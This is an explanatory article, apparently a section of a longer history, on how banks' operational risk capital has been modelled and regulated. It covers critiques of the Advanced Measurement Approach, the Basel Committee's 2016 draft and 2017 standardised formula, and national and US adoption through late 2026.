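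In *A Tale of Tails* (2006), Dutta and Perry, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared common methods of modelling operational risk on losses that US banks had reported to their supervisors. According to a trade press report, *Boston Fed assess op risk models*, different models for the same institution could give "materially different capital estimates", and some techniques, including extreme value theory, might be unsuitable for operational risk. Dutta and Perry still thought that banks could model the risk, and found that their own new techniques performed consistently better.

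Ames and colleagues cite work from 2005 and 2006 in which estimates of operational risk capital differed by a factor of ten and even twenty. They compare this with market risk, the best understood of the three main risks. When the Basel Committee asked 15 banks to calculate market risk capital for the same hypothetical portfolios, the highest answers were two to three times the lowest.

The Pareto curve in the example has an infinite average loss when α is 1 or less, because enormous losses do not become rare fast enough to offset their size. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) summarises Marco Moscadelli's 2004 analysis of losses that the Basel Committee had collected from many banks. His estimates of α for the eight business lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, though only two were significantly so at the 95% level.

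Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, warned about the effects of such heavy tails on risk management, especially diversification. A bank normally expects two independent businesses to need less capital together than apart. Under the single-loss approximation, two identical businesses with Pareto tails together need 2<sup>1/α</sup> times as much capital as one. This factor is 1.8 when α = 1.2, so combining the businesses saves capital, but it rises to 2.7 when α = 0.7, so the combined business needs more capital than the two would separately. If the mean is infinite, the bank also has no finite expected loss to deduct from its capital requirement, although the 99.9% quantile remains finite.

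Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, object that no bank can lose more than its entire value. A model might allow a $15 billion loss at a bank worth $10 billion, but for the bank this is no worse than losing $10 billion. This ceiling means that the mean must be finite, and the data appear to have an infinite mean only because the ceiling is far above any recorded loss. Cirillo and Taleb therefore fit the tail as usual, then adjust it smoothly so that no loss exceeds the ceiling.

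They are right that losses have a limit, but this does little to help a supervisor set capital. If the limit is the whole value of the bank, it is higher than most of the losses the requirement is supposed to cover, and estimates below it remain as uncertain as before. Chen and Wang also warn that imposing a limit, or replacing the tail with a lighter one, can give varying or even misleading results.

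### Estimates that were too high on average

Errors in σ do not cancel out in the capital estimates. In the worked example, an estimate of σ that is 0.35 too low gives capital of €66 million, and one that is 0.35 too high gives €870 million. Their average is €468 million, nearly twice the correct €240 million. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. The capital formula is exponential in σ, so an overestimate of σ raises capital more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

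Opdyke (2014), in *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness*, measured the error in capital estimates by simulation. He chose a loss distribution for which the correct capital was $391 million, drew 1,000 sets of losses from it and estimated capital from each set as a bank would. The estimates averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of more than $834 million. The simulated losses were independent and all came from the same distribution, which is rarely true of real losses.

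Opdyke headed operational risk modelling at GE Capital, a finance company that US regulators had made subject to the AMA, and his proposed correction to the estimator would have lowered its capital requirement. But the bias follows from the mathematics, and anyone can reproduce it with simulated losses.

Shevchenko and Temnov warn that a bank may significantly underestimate the capital it needs if it treats its fitted parameters as exact, which was common practice. This can happen even with a model whose estimates are too high on average. In the worked example with ten years of data, the average estimate is about 28% too high because a few estimates are enormous, but about half are too low. A bank with one of the low estimates runs a much greater risk than the standard allows. Averaged over all the estimates a bank might obtain, the chance that next year's loss exceeds its capital is about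 1 in 580 instead of the intended 1 in 1,000.

### Why losses could not settle the matter

Supervisors could not wait for losses to show which models were wrong. If a bank's 99.9% figure is correct, the bank has a 99.0% chance of going ten years without a loss above it. If the true chance of exceeding the figure is ten times higher, the bank still has a 90.4% chance of doing so. A supervisor who initially thought these two cases equally likely would, after ten years without such a loss, still put the probability of the second case at 48%.

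If the bank's model were the bad one, the supervisor would have to watch the bank for about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one excess loss. An excess loss within ten years would be much stronger evidence, since it is nearly ten times as likely under the bad model as under the good one. But by then the bank would have suffered the loss that the capital was meant to absorb.

Pooling banks' records would improve the test. Sixty-five banks, the number of firms in ORX, accumulate 650 bank-years in a decade. They would expect 0.65 excess losses in total if every bank's model were right, and 6.5 if every model understated the probability of such a loss by a factor of ten. A supervisor with all the records could tell those cases apart if the banks' losses were independent, but the mortgage settlements showed that the largest losses can hit several banks at once for the same reason.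 The test would also assess the industry's models only as a group, so it would not show which bank's model had failed.

### Litigation losses and the assumption of independence

Legal losses dominated the data even before the financial crisis. In 2004, US supervisors collected records of about 1.5 million losses from 23 banks, and Shevchenko and Peters reproduce the results for losses of $10,000 or more. External fraud in retail banking accounted for 34% of these losses but less than 3% of the total amount. "Clients, products and business practices", the event type that covers most legal claims, accounted for 9% of the losses and 80% of the total amount. Within that type, the losses that banks had not assigned to any of the eight business lines made up 0.4% of all losses and 67% of the total amount, or about 73 losses a year averaging nearly $80 million each.

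After the crisis the sums became far larger. Ames and colleagues report that US regulators imposed fines and penalties of $31.3 billion on financial institutions in 2012, $43.4 billion in 2013 and $61.7 billion in 2014. Penalties for rigging LIBOR had reached $5.8 billion by early 2015.

These losses did not fit the usual model, which treats each loss as an independent event and assumes that the number of losses in a year is unrelated to their size. Careless mortgage lending before the crisis, a single practice, led to claims that were both numerous and large. In its annual stress tests, the Federal Reserve asked banks to model operational losses as dependent on economic conditions such as unemployment, rather than as independent events. But the same banks had to set capital with models that usually left out economic conditions.

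Legal cases also took years to resolve. A bank might stop a practice in 2008 and pay for it in 2013, and the payment would then count in its loss data as evidence of its risk in 2014. Ames and colleagues complain that a new record loss tended to raise the modelled requirement regardless of what the bank had since done to prevent another. This complaint has some force for a discontinued mortgage product but less for litigation as a whole, because the next large claim may well come from a practice that nobody yet regards as a problem.

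### Other banks' losses

Adding a single loss from another bank's records could greatly increase a bank's capital estimate. If the bank in the worked example adds an external loss of €100 million to its own 100 recorded losses, its estimate of σ rises from 2.5 to about 2.62, and its capital estimate from €240 million to about €414 million.

Ames and colleagues write that what enriches one bank's data can be an "infection" for another's. The LIBOR penalties could drive the capital requirement of a bank that had no part in setting LIBOR. Because ORX removed the details of each loss, such a bank could rarely show that a particular loss was irrelevant to it. Supervisors generally accepted filters based on geography and business line. They were sceptical of statistical arguments for excluding a loss, with some reason, because a bank gains from excluding any large loss and almost never from excluding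 a small one.

External records could also mislead. Horbenko and colleagues point out that they contain disproportionately many very large losses, because companies report losses to outsiders only above a threshold, which was $1 million in one commercial database. Shevchenko and Peters identify a bias in the other direction, since records from firms that collapsed are usually missing. In a data collection published by the BIS, losses also varied by region. Relative to size, the typical Japanese bank had far fewer losses of €20,000 or more than banks elsewhere, while typical banks in North America, Brazil and India had more. The figures alone do not show how much of this variation reflects real differences in risk and how much reflects differences in record-keeping.

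The Basel grid made capital requirements depend partly on chance, because the effect of a loss depended on the cell to which the bank assigned it. In a cell with 100 recorded losses, the €100 million loss would raise the cell's capital by more than €170 million. In a cell with 10,000 losses of the same kind, it would raise capital by about €22 million, or less than 1%. The choice between two defensible classifications could therefore affect the requirement more than a year's work on controls.

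### Scenarios and controls that could only raise capital

Scenario analysis and control factors, which were meant to fill gaps in the loss records, relied on the judgement of the bank's own staff. Shevchenko and Peters call scenario analysis "very subjective" and say that many of the managers taking part may not have a sound knowledge of probability. Studies they cite suggest that experts cope best with questions about how often a loss above a given amount might occur. Even so, an answer such as "once in 50 years" is a guess about a loss the bank may never have had.

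US supervisors feared that banks would manipulate these inputs by describing mild scenarios and rating their own controls highly. According to Ames and colleagues, the supervisors strongly preferred models tied to recorded losses and usually kept scenarios and control factors outside the capital model or in a supplementary role. The industry widely believed that supervisors would let these inputs raise the capital requirement but never lower it. Ames and colleagues accept that the fear of bias was "not unreasonable", but think supervisors should have examined the inputs closely and allowed lower capital requirements where the evidence supported them.

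This asymmetry undid much of the original case for the AMA. The Committee had wanted capital requirements to respond quickly when a bank improved its controls. Under US practice, a bank that replaced a faulty payments system could get a lower requirement only as its loss records slowly improved, and for rare, severe losses they might not improve visibly for decades. A bank that candidly described a frightening scenario might have to hold more capital for it, so in preventing one kind of gaming, supervisors also gave banks a reason not to look too hard for problems.

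Several large European banks obtained some of the capital reduction that Basel II allowed for insurance, but Ames and colleagues knew of no US bank that had. US regulators doubted that insurers would pay large claims promptly, or at all.

### What banks reported

The resulting capital figures differed greatly between countries. Ames and colleagues collected the public disclosures of 16 large European, Australian and Canadian banks. Operational risk averaged 9% of these banks' risk-weighted assets in 2008 and 13% in 2012, while their operational risk-weighted assets rose from $559 billion to $737 billion. At eight large US banks in mid-2014, the median share was 24%, with a range of 16% to 32%.

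Ames and colleagues think it more likely that the US banks' approved models gave far more conservative results than that the banks had about twice as much operational risk. European supervisors allowed more expert judgement, while American ones tied the models to loss data that were full of legal settlements. But US banks also faced much greater legal liability, so part of the gap may have been real. The two groups' figures are also two years apart, and a bank's share depends partly on how much credit and market risk it has. Outcomes were too rare to check the models against, so nobody could separate these explanations, and a supervisor comparing a bank at 13% with one at 24% could not tell from the figures which was riskier.

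### The modellers' replies

Many of the critics were modellers who wanted to repair the method. Some turned to robust statistics, which limits how much any single observation can affect an estimate. Horbenko and colleagues show that in a sample of 5,000 losses, five freak events are enough to make a directly observed 99.9% quantile meaningless. Fitting a curve in the standard way is usually no safer, because there is no limit to how much an extreme loss can change the result. Their robust estimators limit this effect, but are somewhat less precise when the model is exactly right. Ames and colleagues observe, however, that the outliers in operational risk may be the most informative observations. A method that gives less weight to a $5 billion settlement will produce steadier estimates even if another such settlement is likely.

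Others used Bayesian methods, which start from an estimate based on external data or expert opinion and update it as the bank's own losses arrive. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) illustrates the advantage with simulated data for a cell whose true rate is 0.6 losses a year. The first four years contain no losses, so the bank's records alone give an estimated rate of zero. Starting from a rate of 0.5, based on external data, keeps the estimate above zero. Bayesian methods also let a bank include parameter uncertainty in the capital figure, as Shevchenko and Temnov recommend. In the far tail, though, the bank's own losses rarely correct the starting estimate, so the capital figure depends heavily on who chose that estimate.

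Ames and colleagues proposed that regulators, who can see many banks' data, should set the shape of the tail for each event type and leave banks to estimate only the scale. This would make banks' figures stable and comparable. In the worked example, if a regulator correctly set σ at 2.5 and the bank estimated only μ, the 95% range for capital after ten years would narrow to between €147 million and €392 million. But if the true σ were 2.8, the bank's estimates would centre on €240 million when it needed €733 million, and all banks given the same σ would share this error instead of each making its own.

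Ames and colleagues also suggested estimating a less extreme quantile, such as 95%, and multiplying it by a factor set by regulators. The market risk rules already worked this way, with a 99% quantile and a multiplier of three to four. The 95% quantile is easier to estimate because it lies much closer to the data. The single-loss approximation is rougher at this level, but it implies that the uncertainty about σ after ten years would produce a sixfold range instead of a thirteenfold one. However, the regulator would need a multiplier of about 17 to reach the 99.9% quantile if σ were 2.5, and about 25 if it were 2.8, so the answer would still depend on the unknown tail through the regulator's choice of multiplier. They acknowledge that the idea needed testing.

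They also suggested averaging several competing models, as the Federal Reserve appeared to do when it made its own estimates of operational losses for the stress tests. Averaging protects a bank from the peculiarities of one model, but it would not help much if all the models drew on the same few large losses.

Collecting losses had benefits beyond the capital figure. Shevchenko and Peters note that most banks had not previously recorded operational losses, because it was expensive and nobody required it. By the time of the BIS data collection, banks had made considerable progress since a similar exercise in 2002. Ames and colleagues add that recording even modest losses can make staff more alert to operational risk, and that experts who meet to imagine a severe loss often find new ways to prevent it. A bank could keep its loss database and scenario meetings without using them to calculate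 a 99.9% quantile. Ames and colleagues concluded that capital requirements should rest on simpler and more standardised methods until people understood operational risk better.

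## 2014–2017: The Basel Committee withdraws the models

The Basel Committee began its overhaul of operational risk capital with the simple formulas and turned to the models later. In October 2014 it proposed replacing the basic indicator approach and the older standardised approach, but left the AMA in place. The Committee observed that operational losses had become more frequent and severe during and after the financial crisis, yet capital requirements under the simple methods had "remained stable or even fallen". Peters and colleagues, who quote the passage, add that regulators had not recalibrated either method since 2004.

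Both methods tied capital to gross income, which tends to fall in a crisis. If a bank lost €2 billion on trading in 2008 but still had positive gross income for the year, the loss would have lowered its three-year average income by €667 million. Its charge under the basic indicator approach, which was 15% of that average, would have fallen by €100 million.

The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the simpler approaches* (2014) therefore replaced gross income with a new measure of size, the business indicator. It uses much the same items from a bank's accounts but largely stops them from cancelling out. For example, trading results count at their absolute value, so a €2 billion loss raises the indicator as much as a €2 billion profit. The Committee also dropped the eight business lines because it had found that they were not a significant driver of risk. It had found that risk did depend on size,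 though not in simple proportion, so larger banks would have to hold capital equal to a higher percentage of the indicator.

### A simple formula with a model behind it

To set those percentages, the Committee used a loss distribution model to estimate how much capital banks of different sizes should have. Peters and colleagues describe the procedure, which the Committee called OpCar (operational risk capital-at-risk). For each bank, the Committee took four yearly figures from 2005 to 2009: the number of losses above €10,000, the number above €20,000, the total value of those above €20,000, and the largest single loss. It fitted up to six severity curves to these figures, calculated a 99.9% quantile from each with the single-loss approximation, and averaged the results. Of the 270 banks in its survey, 121 had good enough data. The Committee then compared the estimates with 20 measures from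 the banks' accounts and chose the business indicator as the best predictor.

Banks would only have had to apply a percentage, but that percentage came from the kind of model whose reliability was in dispute. Peters and colleagues tested the fitting step on a simulated bank whose true 99.9% quantile was €459 million. They divided 1,000 years of its losses into 200 five-year blocks and estimated the quantile from each block. The fitting equations did not always have a single solution, so they tried two search methods. The average estimate was €470 million with the first and €1.06 billion with the second. When they let the parameters range more widely, both averages exceeded €4 trillion.

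The Committee would probably have caught the absurd cases, because it rejected fits that implied an implausible number of losses for a bank's size. Averaging over 121 banks also evens out random errors, but not errors that all the banks share. The choice of years probably caused a shared error. Most of the lawsuits that followed the crisis were not settled until 2012 or 2013, according to Peters and colleagues, so data from 2005 to 2009 would have missed many of the largest losses.

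### Why the Committee removed the AMA

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk*, published on 4 March 2016, went much further. It proposed to replace both the AMA and the simple methods with one formula for every bank. After reviewing how banks modelled operational risk and the capital figures they arrived at, the Committee objected to the AMA's "inherent complexity" and to modelling practices that varied too widely for the results to be comparable. It concluded that these two faults had made risk-weighted assets more variable and had "eroded confidence in risk-weighted capital ratios".

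Confidence in capital ratios matters because investors, other banks and foreign supervisors use these published figures to judge whether a bank is safe. Many of them stopped believing the ratios during the crisis. The Basel Committee's final standard, *Basel III* (2017), describes that loss of confidence and adds that the Committee's own studies had found "a worrying degree of variability" in banks' calculations. The Committee wanted to restore the credibility of the whole ratio, including the part for operational risk. It was stricter on operational risk than on credit risk, for which banks could still use their own models within limits.

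The Committee withdrew the models without claiming that operational risk cannot be measured. It still wanted a separate charge for operational risk, thought a bank's past losses informative enough to include in the formula, and promised that the new method would have "the risk sensitivity of an advanced approach". Daníelsson and colleagues had come close to claiming in 2001 that operational risk could not be measured, at least with the data and technology of the time. *Just scrap operational risk*, in the financial magazine GlobalCapital, makes that claim outright. "Measuring what cannot be measured gives a false impression of safety", it argues, and regulators who find the extra capital useful should simply ask for more capital.

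Banks' figures could have been comparable without being accurate, for example if every bank had used the same wrong value for the tail parameter σ. Even with accurate models, two banks' figures would not have been comparable if one supervisor allowed a deduction for insurance and the other did not. Evidence from the previous decade cast doubt on the accuracy of estimates of the 99.9% quantile, but the Committee removed the models without deciding whether an easier target would have worked.

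### The 2016 formula

The March 2016 draft starts with a business component, B, which is a percentage of the business indicator. The percentage is 11% on the first €1 billion and rises through five bands to 29% on anything above €30 billion. The draft then adjusts for a bank's own losses over the past ten years, through a loss component, L:

L = 7 × (average yearly losses) + 7 × (average yearly losses from events above €10 million) + 5 × (average yearly losses from events above €100 million)

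A euro lost to card fraud therefore counts seven times, and a euro lost in a €200 million settlement nineteen times. For banks with an indicator above €1 billion, the capital charge in millions of euros is

K = 110 + (B − 110) × ln(e − 1 + L/B)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. When L equals B, the logarithm is 1 and the charge is B. The logarithm also dampens the effect of losses, so doubling L never raises the charge by more than about a third.

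### Replies from the industry

The American Bankers Association supported a simpler, standardised calculation but asked for changes to the method (Carter, 2016, *ABA offers revisions to Basel Committee's operational risk framework proposal*). Large US banks had reason to accept the end of the AMA, because regulators had obliged them to use it and it had given them much higher operational risk figures than their foreign competitors reported. Even so, the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics expected the draft to raise the capital charge for most large US banks, and to raise it more steeply for European ones (*Operational Risk-Based Capital*, 2016).

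Peters and colleagues wanted to keep the models. Their best-known objection comes from a simulation of 1,000 years of losses at a small, a medium and a large bank, each with constant risk and a business indicator fixed at €2 billion. A bank's capital charge under the draft formula could still more than double from one year to the next, so if two banks had identical risk, one could face more than twice the other's charge. In a second test, they raised the indicator to €14.7 billion, the level at which the formula's long-run charge matched the true 99.9% quantile of €1.87 billion, and the charge still doubled at times.

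The formula shows how large a loss it takes to produce such a jump. Suppose a bank like the small one, with B at €260 million, has lost an average of €12 million a year for ten years, with no single loss above €10 million. L is then €84 million and the charge is €217 million. A single loss of €1 billion adds €100 million to the yearly average and nineteen times that amount, €1.9 billion, to L, which raises the charge to €445 million. Even with the heavier of the two tails in the simulation (σ = 2.8), the small bank would suffer a loss that large only about once in 1,600 years.

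Peters and colleagues compared the draft formula's capital figure with its own long-run average. They did not compare it with the estimate from an AMA model refitted to the same losses, which would also have jumped. If the bank in the earlier worked example added a €1 billion loss to its 100 recorded losses, its estimate of σ would rise from 2.5 to about 2.7, and its capital estimate from €240 million to about €570 million. Their simulation is therefore good evidence that the draft formula was unstable, but it offers little support for keeping the AMA.

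Peters and colleagues also object to the draft's incentives, for reasons that do not depend on the simulation. The draft dropped three of the AMA's four required inputs (external data, scenarios and control factors) and kept only a bank's own losses, so a bank that improved its controls would wait years for a lower charge. They call the draft a "most formidable disincentive to report losses", since a bank could ignore a loss, split it up or book it as a credit loss. Because the percentages rose with size, a large bank could also lower its required capital by breaking itself up. In their example, a bank with an indicator of €32 billion and a loss component of €4 billion would need €5.77 billion of capital, while two halves of the same bank would need a total of €5.39 billion. They acknowledge that regulators might welcome smaller banks, but in some of their other examples the halves would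 have had far too little capital for their risk.

They proposed to standardise the AMA. Every bank would model the same 56 cells, with a Poisson distribution for frequency and a single flexible family of curves for severity. Regulators would choose a core set of risk indicators, such as staff overload or failed controls, and each bank would use its own records to estimate how strongly these affected its losses. This would have resolved much of the complaint about comparability, but the models would still have been complex and the missing data would still have been unavailable.

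Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) also defended modelling, in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*. They worked for the banks Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, and all three had helped to write the 2009 paper that found many of the AMA's data problems "insurmountable". They had not changed their minds about the data, which they said did not allow anyone to estimate the once-in-a-thousand-years loss "with any degree of precision", and they thought choosing that target virtually guaranteed results that were neither stable nor comparable. But they blamed the target rather than modelling itself, and suggested a more attainable standard, industry benchmarks and a narrower range of permitted methods.

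Their main complaint about the draft was that it barely distinguished between safe and dangerous banks. If two banks had the same size and the same average losses, but one had only small losses and the other only very large ones, the draft could give the second at most 1.5 times the capital of the first. Mignola and colleagues estimate that under a quantile model, the figures for banks near these two extremes would differ by a factor of about 33. In one set of their simulated banks, all with an indicator of €20 billion and the same loss component, the draft charge was always €4.28 billion, while the true 99.9% quantile ranged from €1.0 billion to €13.1 billion.

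The larger numbers deserve less weight, because most of the simulated banks with the heaviest tails had fewer losses than the minimum Mignola and colleagues had set for a realistic bank. Without the cases that clearly failed, the top of that last range drops to roughly €3 billion. The charge would still have been about four times too high for one bank and only modestly too high for another.

They also report that the draft formula gave more variable results than a simple internal model. They tried 134 realistic combinations of loss frequency and severity. For each, they generated 100 ten-year loss histories, then applied both the draft formula and a fitted lognormal model. But they drew a new business indicator each time, because banks of quite different sizes can have similar losses, and they attribute the formula's variability mainly to this. They also generated the losses from a lognormal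 distribution, so the internal model always assumed the right type of distribution, which no real bank could count on. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that size is a poor guide to a bank's operational risk.

The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, also thought the formula was too simple for such a varied risk. It wanted the Committee to take better account of losses that take years to emerge, and of fee-earning business, where misconduct in selling mortgage securities and payment protection insurance had caused very large losses.

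### The final standard

The Committee published the final standard on 7 December 2017. It kept the decision to remove the models and simplified the formula. The Basel Committee sets the business component at 12% of the first €1 billion of the business indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. The loss component is 15 times a bank's average yearly operational losses over ten years. The capital charge is the business component times an internal loss multiplier:

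multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business component)<sup>0.8</sup>)

A bank with a business indicator of €10 billion has a business component of 12% of €1 billion plus 15% of €9 billion, or €1.47 billion. If its losses average €98 million a year, its loss component is also €1.47 billion, the multiplier is 1, and the charge equals the business component. Other loss records give these results:

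| Average yearly losses | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 | €0.80 billion |
| €49 million | €0.74 billion | 0.83 | €1.22 billion |
| €98 million | €1.47 billion | 1.00 | €1.47 billion |
| €196 million | €2.94 billion | 1.24 | €1.82 billion |
| €980 million | €14.7 billion | 2.08 | €3.06 billion |

A bank with no recorded losses must still hold capital equal to 54% of the business component, and one with ten times the losses of its average peer must hold about twice as much as that peer. Anyone with the bank's accounts and its loss total can check the calculation in a minute, which nobody could do with an AMA model. In exchange, the Committee gave up the 99.9% standard along with the models that were supposed to meet it, so the charge no longer corresponds to any stated probability of loss.

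Large banks gained most from the changes to the draft, because the final rates rise far less steeply with size:

| Business indicator | Business component, 2016 draft | Business component, 2017 standard |
|---|---|---|
| €2 billion | €0.26 billion | €0.27 billion |
| €10 billion | €1.74 billion | €1.47 billion |
| €40 billion | €9.24 billion | €6.27 billion |

The flatter rates also removed most of the reward for breaking up a bank. Splitting a bank with an indicator of €32 billion into two equal banks would have cut the total business component by €680 million under the draft and by €90 million under the final standard.

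In another concession, the Committee let national supervisors set the multiplier at 1 for all their banks, so that past losses would not affect capital. The news leaked early, and *Revised SMA could allow banks to ignore past op risk losses*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net, predicted that capital would rise much less than under the 2016 draft, which one industry survey had estimated would raise it by 75%. The Committee had promised simplicity, comparability and risk sensitivity, and a second Risk.net article, *U-turn on SMA comparability sparks anger*, said it appeared to have abandoned all three. That is too harsh on simplicity, since the final formula has fewer bands and a plainer loss component than the draft. The critics had a point about comparability, since the Committee had withdrawn the AMA partly because practice varied too much between banks, and it now allowed the treatment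 of losses to vary between countries.

The Committee moved further away from the modellers on risk sensitivity. The draft had given extra weight to losses above €10 million and €100 million, but the final loss component counts every euro equally. A bank that loses €98 million a year through thousands of card frauds now has the same charge as a bank of the same size that pays one €980 million settlement in ten years. The factor of 1.5, which Mignola and colleagues had found too small, fell to 1.

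The revision did not remove the instability that Peters and colleagues had found. Under the final formula, the small bank with an indicator of €2 billion and average losses of €12 million a year has a charge of €241 million. A single €1 billion loss still doubles the charge, to €485 million, unless the bank's supervisor has fixed the multiplier at 1.

Banks also still have an incentive to hide losses. For a bank whose multiplier is 1, recording another €10 million loss raises the charge by about €4.4 million for the ten years that the loss stays in the average. As a safeguard, the Committee lets a bank benefit from a low loss total only if its records are reliable. A bank whose data do not meet the Committee's standards must hold at least the full business component, and its supervisor may impose a multiplier above 1. It is harder to catch a bank that keeps good records but books an operational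 loss as a credit loss.

Estimates of the overall effect on capital were far below the 75% estimated for the draft. The Committee expected a relatively neutral impact, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. *Op risk standard will hike capital by 11%*, a Risk.net article, forecast a moderate rise that would depend on national choices. A later Committee study, reported in Risk.net's *Basel III op risk capital savings dissipate for G-Sibs*, examined global systemically important banks, those whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. It found that the median bank would need 5.1% less operational risk capital based on data from the end of 2017, compared with a 19% saving based on data from the end of 2015.

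## 2018–2026: The replacement formula in national rules

The Basel Committee's 2017 standard took effect only where a country wrote it into its own rules, which took at least five years in each of the jurisdictions below. Each country also had to decide whether to use the internal loss multiplier or fix it at 1, so that a bank's past losses would not affect its capital requirement.

### Where a bank's own losses count

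ORX keeps a list of these decisions:

| Jurisdiction | Start date | Do a bank's own losses count? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | No |
| Canada | February 2023 | Yes |
| Singapore | July 2024 | Yes |
| European Union | January 2025 | No |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | Yes |
| South Africa | July 2025 | Yes, in the latest draft |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | No |
| India | No date yet | Yes |

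Whether a country counts losses can greatly affect an individual bank's charge. In the earlier example of a bank with a business indicator of €10 billion, the charge is €1.47 billion if the country ignores losses, but a loss-free record lowers it to €0.80 billion if the country counts them. Some countries that count losses make exceptions for small banks. India sets the multiplier at 1 for banks with an indicator below 80 billion rupees, and Singapore lets its smaller banks choose whether to count losses.

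ORX summarises the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) reasons for ignoring past losses. The multiplier grows more slowly as losses increase, and the PRA prefers to handle banks with very large losses through its own, more flexible Pillar 2 methods. It also thinks that rare, severe losses differ too much for one to be a good guide to the next. Finally, losses become less informative as a bank's business changes, but the formula gives a loss from nine years ago the same weight as one from last year.

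As an example of the last objection, if the bank with a €10 billion indicator has had only one loss in ten years, a €980 million settlement, its charge is €1.47 billion. When the settlement drops out of the ten-year average, the charge falls to €0.80 billion, although nothing about the bank has changed.

### The US proposals of 2023 and 2026

US regulators had not adopted the formula by early December 2026. According to a memo to the Federal Reserve Board by Aiken, Barger and colleagues, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026), the largest and most internationally active US banks, known as Category I and II firms, calculate their capital ratios twice. One calculation uses standard formulas, and the other uses the banks' own models, including the AMA. The standard calculation contains no operational risk charge. Even so, it usually produces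 the higher requirement, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a comment letter from five trade groups. The AMA therefore remained in US rules after 2017, but its results seldom determined how much capital a bank needed.

In July 2023 the three federal agencies proposed to replace the AMA with a version of the Basel formula and to apply it to all banks with $100 billion or more in assets (Mondaq, *Overhaul of Regulatory Capital Requirements Proposed by US Banking Regulators*). A bank's charge would depend on its activities, and a record of operational losses would raise it. The Federal Reserve (2023) wanted to count losses so that the charge would be more sensitive to risk and banks would have an incentive to reduce that risk.

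The agencies' staff estimated that the whole package would raise large banks' capital requirements by 16%. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest banks, attributed 78% of the increase to operational risk. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, objected in a statement (Federal Reserve, 2023) that the annual stress tests already projected just under $200 billion of operational losses. The proposal would add nearly $2 trillion of operational risk-weighted assets to the standard calculation. At the 8% minimum plus the smallest permitted stress buffer of 2.5%, banks would need about $210 billion of capital for those assets, which is consistent with Waller's warning that the requirement could more than double. He complained that the proposal did not discuss why banks needed the extra charge.

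Banks that rely on fees also objected to how the Basel formula treats fee business. It counts the larger of fee income and fee expenses, without subtracting one from the other, so a bank that holds securities for clients or manages their investments can have a high business indicator even if it makes few loans. Federal Financial Analytics (2023) warned that such banks could find it especially hard to compete with nonbanks. Debevoise (2026), a law firm, recalls "significant public backlash and internal dissent" over the proposal. The Financial Services Forum also defended the existing models as sensitive to risk. Its members had little to lose by praising the AMA, because an AMA figure rarely affected their capital, while the new charge would have.

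In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a revised plan that no longer adjusted the charge for past losses, according to ORX. His successor, Michelle Bowman, kept that change in the agencies' March 2026 proposal. This version removes banks' own models for both credit and operational risk, as RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) notes. Only Category I and II firms would have to use it, though other banks could choose to. It keeps the Basel rates of 12%, 15% and 18%, with the thresholds in dollars.

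PwC's *Our Take* (2026) describes two changes in the US version of the Basel formula that favour fee businesses. Banks could subtract non-interest expenses from non-interest income, and they would count only 30% of the amounts from investment management, custody and similar services. Suppose a custody bank earns $10 billion a year in fees, has no other income, and has $4 billion of expenses that it could subtract under the US version. The Basel formula counts the full $10 billion and produces a charge of $1.47 billion. The US version would count 30% of the $6 billion difference, or $1.8 billion, and produce a charge of $240 million.

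The agencies justify the discount with historical data showing that operational losses in these businesses are materially lower, but the Basel Committee found in 2014 that business lines were not a significant driver of risk. Both findings could be right, since the agencies single out a few services and the Committee tested a whole classification of business lines. However, the agencies use the industry's past losses to set the discount and give a bank's own losses no weight, because the proposal drops the internal loss multiplier. PwC says dropping it brings the United States closer to Europe. Banks would still have to collect and report their losses, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*.

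Smaller banks that keep to the standard approach would face an even cruder charge. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) reports that the agencies would add five percentage points to the risk weight of every home loan to cover the operational risk of mortgage lending. On a $200,000 loan, this would add $10,000 to risk-weighted assets and $800 to required capital, whatever the lender's record.

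Banks and regulators now argue about accounting definitions instead of models. The Bank Policy Institute wants the business indicator to exclude recharge income, which one part of a banking group pays another for shared services. It also wants operational losses to exclude corrections to a bank's accounts. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the Basel Committee has issued an amendment clarifying how the formula treats rent from investment properties, and has given its members until April 2029 to adopt it. Outsiders can at least follow these disputes, which they could rarely do when the argument was about the tail of an AMA model's loss distribution.

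Only one Federal Reserve governor voted against the March 2026 proposals (Mayer Brown, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*, 2026). On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The Board has scheduled its vote for 10 December, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026). As of 6 December the AMA was therefore still part of US capital rules, nine years after the Basel Committee withdrew it. Approval would not end it at once, because the proposal left the starting date open and the trade groups have asked for 2028 at the earliest, with the option to switch sooner.

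### Whether past losses predict future ones

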